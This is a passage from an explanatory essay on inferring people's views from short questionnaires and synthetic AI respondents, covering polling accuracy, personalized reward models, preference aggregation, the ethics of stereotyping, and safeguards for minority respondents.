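Filled-in answers were a reasonable substitute for real ones on average, but a poor one for some people. In the comparison of planning methods, asking half the population each round instead of a tenth raised overall accuracy after four rounds only from 48.8% to 50.7%. For the tenth of people whose predictions depend most on having their real answers, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 54.5%.

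Ding and colleagues also scored the system on how many individual answers it predicted, not on how close it came to the population's percentages. The two systems at the start of this section show that doing well on the first doesn't guarantee doing well on the second. The people the system questions are also not a random sample. Each cluster supplies one respondent, so if one cluster has 500 members and another has 20, a simple average of the replies would give the small cluster far too much weight. Weighting by cluster size would help, but a person at the center of a cluster is unusually typical of it, and we can learn little from her answer about how much the other members disagree.

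### Replacing respondents

Some companies go further and replace human respondents with language models, then report the synthetic answers as a poll. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center test from September 2026 of whether digital twins built from profiles of people could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The twins did a poor job, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

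A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and still get the total right. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy. A model that estimates 95% and 5% is wrong by 15 points for each party, but its estimate of total support, 50%, is correct. A model that estimates 60% and 40% understates the difference between the parties and also gets the total right.

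This seems to happen in practice. Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has run a series of tests. According to *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the company's first study found that synthetic samples came within four points of the population's answers to common political questions. The error averaged ten points for subgroups and could reach 30 for the smallest. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS missed by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

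THESEUS came within about two points on Donald Trump's approval rating and on which party people planned to vote for in Congress. On newer or more obscure questions, it missed by up to 12.8 points. Real polls have measured Trump's approval thousands of times, so a model can do well on that question by roughly reproducing poll results from its training data. A values questionnaire often covers topics that pollsters rarely measure.

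A company also cannot fix the errors by simulating more people. Increasing the number from 500 to 5,000 reduced THESEUS's error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had come from chance, it would have fallen to about 2.2 points. The 5,000 simulated people all come from the same model and share its mistakes, much like a biased sample.

Elections provide a check that doesn't depend on another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic and real polls with the final margins in 14 races. The typical error was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The gap is modest, and 14 races are too few to be conclusive, but real polls also supply much of the information available to a model that generates synthetic ones.

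The group errors are harder to correct because they don't always go the same way. Smith found exaggerated differences, while THESEUS pulled every party's answers towards an even split. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found both patterns, depending on the topic. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and they sometimes distorted the same group differently on the same question. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, which raises questions of fairness.

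A model can learn to predict what share of a population will choose each answer without representing any individuals. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small language model on the share of Americans who chose each answer to about 1,000 questions from OpinionQA. On questions it had not seen, the average distance between its percentages and the real ones fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to make the two sets of percentages match. Making the untrained model less confident by the same amount on every question was enough to reduce the distance to 0.17. The trained model is useful for guessing how a poll might turn out, but it learned from Americans' past answers and can't detect whether their views have changed since.

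### Asking people less

An adaptive questionnaire also predicts most of its answers, but every profile starts from a real person's replies. If opinion shifts, some of those replies will shift too. Researchers can use a few extra questions to correct the predictions for the population as a whole.

Suppose a system has short profiles of 10,000 people and predicts that 50% of them support a policy. Researchers pick 500 at random and ask them directly. In this group, 44% support the policy, but the system had predicted 49%. Its predictions are therefore about five points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 45%. The correction works even if the system's model of people is wrong, because researchers use the 500 real answers to measure the model's error.

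How much the predictions add to those 500 answers depends on *R*², the share of the variation between people that they explain. If the researchers scale the predictions to fit the real answers, the estimate is about as precise as a direct poll of 500 ÷ (1 − *R*²) people. A regression that explains 15% makes the 500 answers equivalent to about 588, and a language model that explains 5%, as in the Twin-2K-500 survey, makes them equivalent to about 526. Predictions this weak can save a pollster a few interviews but can't replace the 500 real answers.

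## Whose values the profile represents

Since a respondent gives only five of the ninety answers in her profile, one can argue that the profile is only partly about her:

1. The system's prior comes from a reference population.
2. A few answers can move that prior only so far.
3. A short profile therefore partly describes other people.

The first premise is true of every method covered so far, because the system bases its predictions about a respondent on other people's answers or writing. A designer could give every group the same prior, but that data would still determine how the system interprets each answer.

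### How far a few answers go

The second premise depends on how common a person's views are. Suppose a population has two groups, and each answer a respondent gives is three times as common in her own group as in the other. The table gives the probability the system assigns to her own group.

| Answers so far | Member of a 60% group | Member of a 2% group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% |
| 1 | 82% | 6% |
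| 2 | 93% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 36% |
| 4 | 99% | 62% |
| 5 | More than 99% | 83% |

The member of the small group passes one half only at the fourth answer and needs five answers to get as far as the other person did after one.

Even this is optimistic, because people don't always answer as their group typically does. If 75% of the small group and 25% of everyone else say yes to each of five questions, a member must say yes to all five before the system gives them more than a 50% chance of belonging to the group. Only 24% of members will. With equally informative questions, the system correctly places 90% of the members of the group that makes up 60% of the population.

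In a population of 10,000, about 84 members of the small group and 153 other people would say yes to the first three questions. The system's 36% probability of belonging to the small group is right for these people taken together, although it describes the 84 badly. Giving both groups an equal prior would make the estimates worse overall. The system would then assign anyone who said yes once a 75% probability of belonging to the small group, when only 6% of such people do.

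A revealing enough question would overcome the prior. If an answer is 100 times as common in the small group as among everyone else, giving it once raises the probability that a person belongs to that group from 2% to 67%. But a system that tries to identify people's groups gains little by asking such a question. Even a perfect test for the small group has an expected gain of only 0.14 bits, because 98% of people would test negative. Suppose the other 98% is split equally between two groups, and 75% of one, 25% of the other and half of the small group say yes to some question. That question has an expected gain of 0.18 bits, so the system would ask it first.

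### Evidence from personalized models

The conclusion therefore follows, but "partly" can mean a little or a lot. Some of the best evidence comes from reward models, which score an AI system's possible replies by how much a user would like them. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on data with common and rare preferences. In one dataset, 85% of users had one of two common types of preference, and the rest had one of three rare types.

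Two methods designed to adapt to each user predicted which of two replies a user preferred. They were right 77% and 78% of the time for users with common preferences, but only 31% and 34% of the time for users with uncommon ones. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The methods had evidently learned the majority's preferences and applied them to the minority too.

The rare preferences were not especially hard to learn. When the researchers trained a model further on the minority's choices alone, its accuracy rose to 83% for the minority and fell to 49% for the majority. Zhao and colleagues attribute the original gap to training that adds up errors over all the data, so common preferences dominate. To correct this, they train a specialist model for each group, then train a single model to reproduce each specialist's judgments. The single model was right 74% of the time for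 the minority and 79% for the majority. Another personalized method had already reached 70% and 78%, so much of the improvement was possible without their method.

Large gaps in accuracy between groups are not inevitable. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalized reward model that was 65.2% accurate when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every example did, although the groups ranged from 18 to 930 examples. However, the system formed these groups itself. If it put someone with unusual preferences in the wrong group, that person's results would count towards that group's score, so the test could miss some of the people most at risk of being misrepresented.

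Language models add a further prior from their training text. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had a model infer the opinions of countries and political groups without asking anyone, by looking for the set of answers that fitted together best. Given these answers as examples, the model predicted further opinions about as well as it did with real survey answers (71.7% correct against 71.2% on a survey of national opinion). But the effect varied widely by country. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not clearly improve for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil.

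Mahbub and colleagues found that, for groups that are rare in the training text, asking people the questions the model was least certain about worked better than asking the same number of arbitrary questions. This is encouraging for adaptive questionnaires, but the tests counted only the most common answer in each country or group as correct. If someone disagreed with most of her compatriots, the tests would count an accurate prediction of her answer as an error.

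### Four choices behind a profile

People's answers determine a profile only within limits that designers set beforehand, such as the choice of reference population. Wang, Wu and Zeevi used 2,058 American personas for a worldwide survey, and reweighting the personas to fit real respondents can't move a prediction outside the range of the personas' own predictions. If no persona has more than an 80% chance of calling religion very important, no mixture of them can reach 95%, even for a respondent from a country where 95% of people say so. The published scores average over all respondents, so they don't show whose predictions are less accurate because of this limit.

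A respondent's profile also can't include the issue she cares about most if the survey never mentions it, however well the system chooses from the question bank. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (Velez, 2024) let participants supply the questions. Each of 820 Americans described an issue that mattered to them, and GPT-4 turned each description into a short topic and left out repeats. Participants then rated the importance of their own issue and eight others. An algorithm showed highly rated issues to later participants more often, while still trying out the rest.

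Velez started the list with eight issues from Gallup polls. Participants rated the cost of living and the affordability of health care near the top, while two of the Gallup issues, "Race Relations" and "Ethics, Moral, and Family Decline", were among the lower-rated. Participants also raised topics that standard lists would probably have left out, such as access to mental health care and privacy protections. Velez also used the method to study misinformation among Latinos and local political concerns, where researchers are even less likely to know what to ask.

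This gives respondents a say in the questions, but the algorithm still favors the majority. If 5% of people rate an issue 5 out of 5 and everyone else rates it 2, its average rating is 2.15, so it will rank below an issue that everyone rates 3. Velez suggests choosing questions at random when rare concerns matter.

The third choice is where to draw the groups. A group can be useful for prediction without being a real community, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) recommends checking whether the same groups appear in new samples and asking people whether the descriptions fit. The number of groups can also matter politically. If every group gets an equal say, splitting one in two doubles its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

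Merging a small group with a larger one can make predictions much worse for the small group while barely changing the average score. Suppose 2% of the population belongs to a group in which 90% would say yes to a question, and a designer merges it with a group that makes up 18% of the population and in which 20% would say yes. In the merged group, 27% would say yes. Even if the system places everyone in the correct group, the average log loss for members of the small group rises from 0.33 to 1.21, much worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. Across the whole population, the average rises by only 0.02.

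The choice of which errors to count therefore matters. An average over respondents gives a group that makes up 2% of them 2% of the influence on the score. In the reward model tests, a standard model that was right about 31% of the minority's choices still had an overall accuracy of 72%. Compared with the best ordinary personalized method, giving the minority's examples more weight raised accuracy for the minority from 70% to 73% but lowered it for the majority from 78% to 76%. Statistics can't settle whether that is a good trade. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this, and treats this as a matter of governance.

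### Stereotyping and the right to be heard

Even if the designers make all four choices well, people disagree about whether a system wrongs a respondent by inferring her views from those of similar people.

Defenders of such inference consider it acceptable if it is accurate and open to correction, as in polling. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, discusses several philosophers with such views. Richard Arneson sees nothing inherently wrong with responding to people based on statistical indicators, and Frederick Schauer doubts that relying on sound generalizations is wrong. A rule against judging people by their group would also have absurd results. It would fault a lost five-year-old in a supermarket for expecting help from a person in uniform, because she is relying on a generalization about employees.

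Critics answer that people are entitled to be heard as individuals. In 1965, Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, refused to serve customers who looked gay because managers regarded young gay customers as troublemakers. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, handed out leaflets calling for concern with "the worth of an individual" and that person's behavior. Beeghly points out that this complaint would stand even if the generalization were statistically true. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes a similar case, in which an employer doubts an ambitious young woman's commitment because other women have left their jobs to raise children. By the same reasoning, a respondent with rare views can object to a profile that attributes common ones to her, even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

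A defender can reply that inferences from the questionnaire are based on what a respondent has said, unlike the judgments of the managers at Dewey's. The realistic alternative may also be worse for her, because few people will answer ninety questions. Without inference, a system might treat everyone alike or take into account only the people willing to complete a long survey.

The critic can reply that polling is a poor analogy. A pollster uses individuals' answers to estimate what a population thinks, and doesn't claim to know the opinion of anyone who wasn't asked. A profile, however, attributes a population's opinions to a particular person. A respondent who said nothing about abortion may reasonably object to a record of her views on it.

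Two philosophers have proposed tests that fall between these positions. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Beeghly discusses, holds that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, argues that it means taking proper account of the choices by which a person has shaped her life. Both tests allow inferences about a person from the groups she belongs to. Eidelson argues that one can respect a person's autonomy while making informed and "suitably humble" predictions about her.

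A questionnaire could pass both tests by giving a respondent's own answers full weight and reporting the uncertainty in the rest of her profile. It would be hard to defend if the profile included a guess about an important attitude that a ten-second question could have covered.

Beeghly doubts that such tests can explain everything wrong with stereotyping. A man whose sect has kept him from learning anything accurate about gay people might silently think of protesters he passes as degenerates. He may have used all the information available to him, but he still wrongs them, and being willing to change his mind later wouldn't excuse the insult. So what is inferred about a person matters, as well as how it is inferred. Wrongly recording that a respondent despises her neighbors is worse than wrongly recording that she opposes a fuel tax.

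### When the profile serves its subject

The strength of these objections depends on how the profile is used. If an AI system uses the profile to adapt to the respondent's own taste, she sees the results and can complain. Most mistakes will be small, such as a reply more formal than she likes. The main concern is that people with unusual preferences will have to complain more often and will get worse service until they do.

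Even here, a designer has to decide what serving her means. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes a system that acts as a delegate, reproducing a person's stated preferences, from one that acts as a trustee, using its judgment about her interests. A trustee might resist a short-term wish that would harm her later, but it needs assumptions about what is good for her, and those again come from someone else.

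### When a model learns from everyone

A developer may instead want a model to reflect the spread of views in a whole population. Individual mistakes then matter less, provided they cancel out. According to Wu and Bodhwani, the developer must say which population the model should match and check more than the overall fit. If 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model predicts that nobody will choose an answer that one person in ten chose.

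Many developers pool many people's comparisons between possible replies and fit a single score for each reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure amounts to a voting rule. When the model doesn't know who made each comparison, and people compare all pairs of replies equally often, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer a reply to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

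The system can learn to prefer a reply that isn't most people's first choice, and the result can depend on which replies are compared. Suppose 55% of people prefer reply A to B and B to C, while 45% prefer B to C and C to A. Most people's first choice is A, which beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so its Borda count is 55%. But B beats C unanimously and gets 45% against A, so its Borda count is 72.5%, and the system learns to prefer B. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won.

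People could also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to like B least, B's count would fall to 45% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that pooled feedback gives people an incentive to do this.

Another problem is that a comparison records which reply someone prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This slightly improves its advice for most users but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. The researchers prove that, in general, no method can recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

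One proposal is for a model to learn a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something hidden, such as income, divides the people who judged the reply. In a test, the model learned from pooled comparisons by raters who had judged either how helpful or how harmless a chatbot's replies were, without being told which. One version of the method attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden differences, compared with 11% and 23% when it learned from the two sets separately.

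The researchers then scored each reply by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior, a standard model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version of the new method. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring by the low end protects people who strongly dislike a reply, but it can also give a small group with extreme views a near-veto.

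### Votes on people's behalf

The case for hearing from people directly is strongest when a system would vote on their behalf. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes AI systems that would work out people's political preferences and advocate for them, perhaps starting outside government with shareholder votes.

Even well-calibrated profiles can produce the wrong result. Suppose a minority makes up 30% of the population, and 80% of the minority and 40% of the majority support a proposal. Overall support is 52%, so the proposal should pass. The system asked each person one question, and 75% of the minority and 25% of the majority said yes. Those who said yes have a 62.5% chance of supporting the proposal, and those who said no have a 45% chance. If the system casts each person's most likely vote, it votes for the proposal on behalf of the 40% who said yes and against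 it on behalf of the other 60%, so the proposal fails.

Each of those votes was the best guess for the person concerned. Adding up the probabilities instead would give the correct 52%, but that would be a poll rather than a vote.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes using a jury of learned reward models to choose between an AI system's possible responses. The method learns a few basic scoring functions from a large set of people's choices, then describes each person by how much weight they give each function. Each resulting model acts as a juror by ranking the responses, and an explicit voting rule picks the winner.

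Fitting a juror's weights takes little work, so researchers can add new people as values change. When there is little evidence about a juror, the method pulls the estimate towards no strong preferences rather than towards the majority's preferences. But the scoring functions still come from the original population. If none of them captures a concern that becomes important later, a new juror's weights can't represent it.

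Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who gave different weights to six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority. The learned jurors ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs the same way the simulated people did. These figures are a best case, because the simulated people followed exactly the kind of scoring rule the system assumed, and Freedman chose each century's values by hand.

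The composition of the jury and the voting rule both affected the outcome. Juries from a single century chose the same response under all four voting rules in seven cases out of nine, while juries that mixed the centuries did so on only one question out of three. On gender equality, a mixed jury usually chose one response if the rule relied on first choices, and another under Borda count or a rule that counts head-to-head victories. Someone still has to choose a voting rule for an explicit jury, but outsiders can see the rule, inspect each ballot and argue for a different method.

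Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from those of the current population. The limit is the sum of errors in learning each juror's weights, chance variation in who joins the jury, and staleness. If the jury includes people from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and the population's values change by at most δ between rounds, staleness adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2. Keeping jurors for more rounds makes the sample larger but gives past opinion more influence.

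None of this entitles an institution to vote for people. A jury that helps choose between draft replies resembles an advisory panel, but one that casts citizens' votes would replace their participation. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* warns that simulated consultation could gradually crowd out slower forms of public engagement when budgets are tight. In an election or a public consultation, people should vote and speak for themselves, unless they have knowingly authorized a system to act for them and can overrule it on each decision.

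### Safeguards

A system can show a respondent her profile, with her own answers marked separately from the predicted ones. She should be able to correct any prediction, and the system should treat the correction as an answer and update its other predictions. After three answers, the member of the 2% group had a 36% probability of belonging to it. One correction as informative as each of those answers would raise that probability to 62%.

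Few people will check eighty-five predictions, so the system shouldn't treat a lack of corrections as agreement. It could show each person the predictions that matter most for the decision being made. Showing only the uncertain predictions would miss mistakes like the high-confidence prediction that the choir singer was a traditional believer.

Reporting uncertainty helps many people but has the same weakness. Suppose the system acts on a group label only if the label's probability exceeds 80%, and otherwise asks more questions. In the earlier example with five questions, it would correctly label about a quarter of the 2% group and ask another two-fifths for more information. It would confidently put the remaining third or so in the majority, because their few answers happened to look typical of it.

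Audits can find errors that respondents don't notice. Researchers ask some people the target questions directly, then compare the system's accuracy across groups, as the tests of digital twins and synthetic polls did. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 20 members of the 2% group, and an accuracy of 60% measured on one answer from each would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. With 500 members, the standard error would be about 2 points, so auditors need to recruit extra people from small groups.

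They also need groups that the system didn't define. Zhao and colleagues avoid fixed categories by relating a model's accuracy for each user to how widely other people share her preferences. On one dataset, a standard reward model's accuracy rose nearly 8 points for every 10-point increase in how widely a user's preferences were shared, a slope of 0.77. Their method reduced the slope to 0.42, so accuracy was still lower for people with rare preferences.

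Correcting one profile doesn't change the reference population or the question bank. If an audit finds that a community's profiles are consistently wrong, the designers need to recruit more of its members into the reference population and let them propose questions. LaCroix argues that affected communities should be able to contest and reshape such design decisions. This requires someone with the authority to change the system when a community objects.
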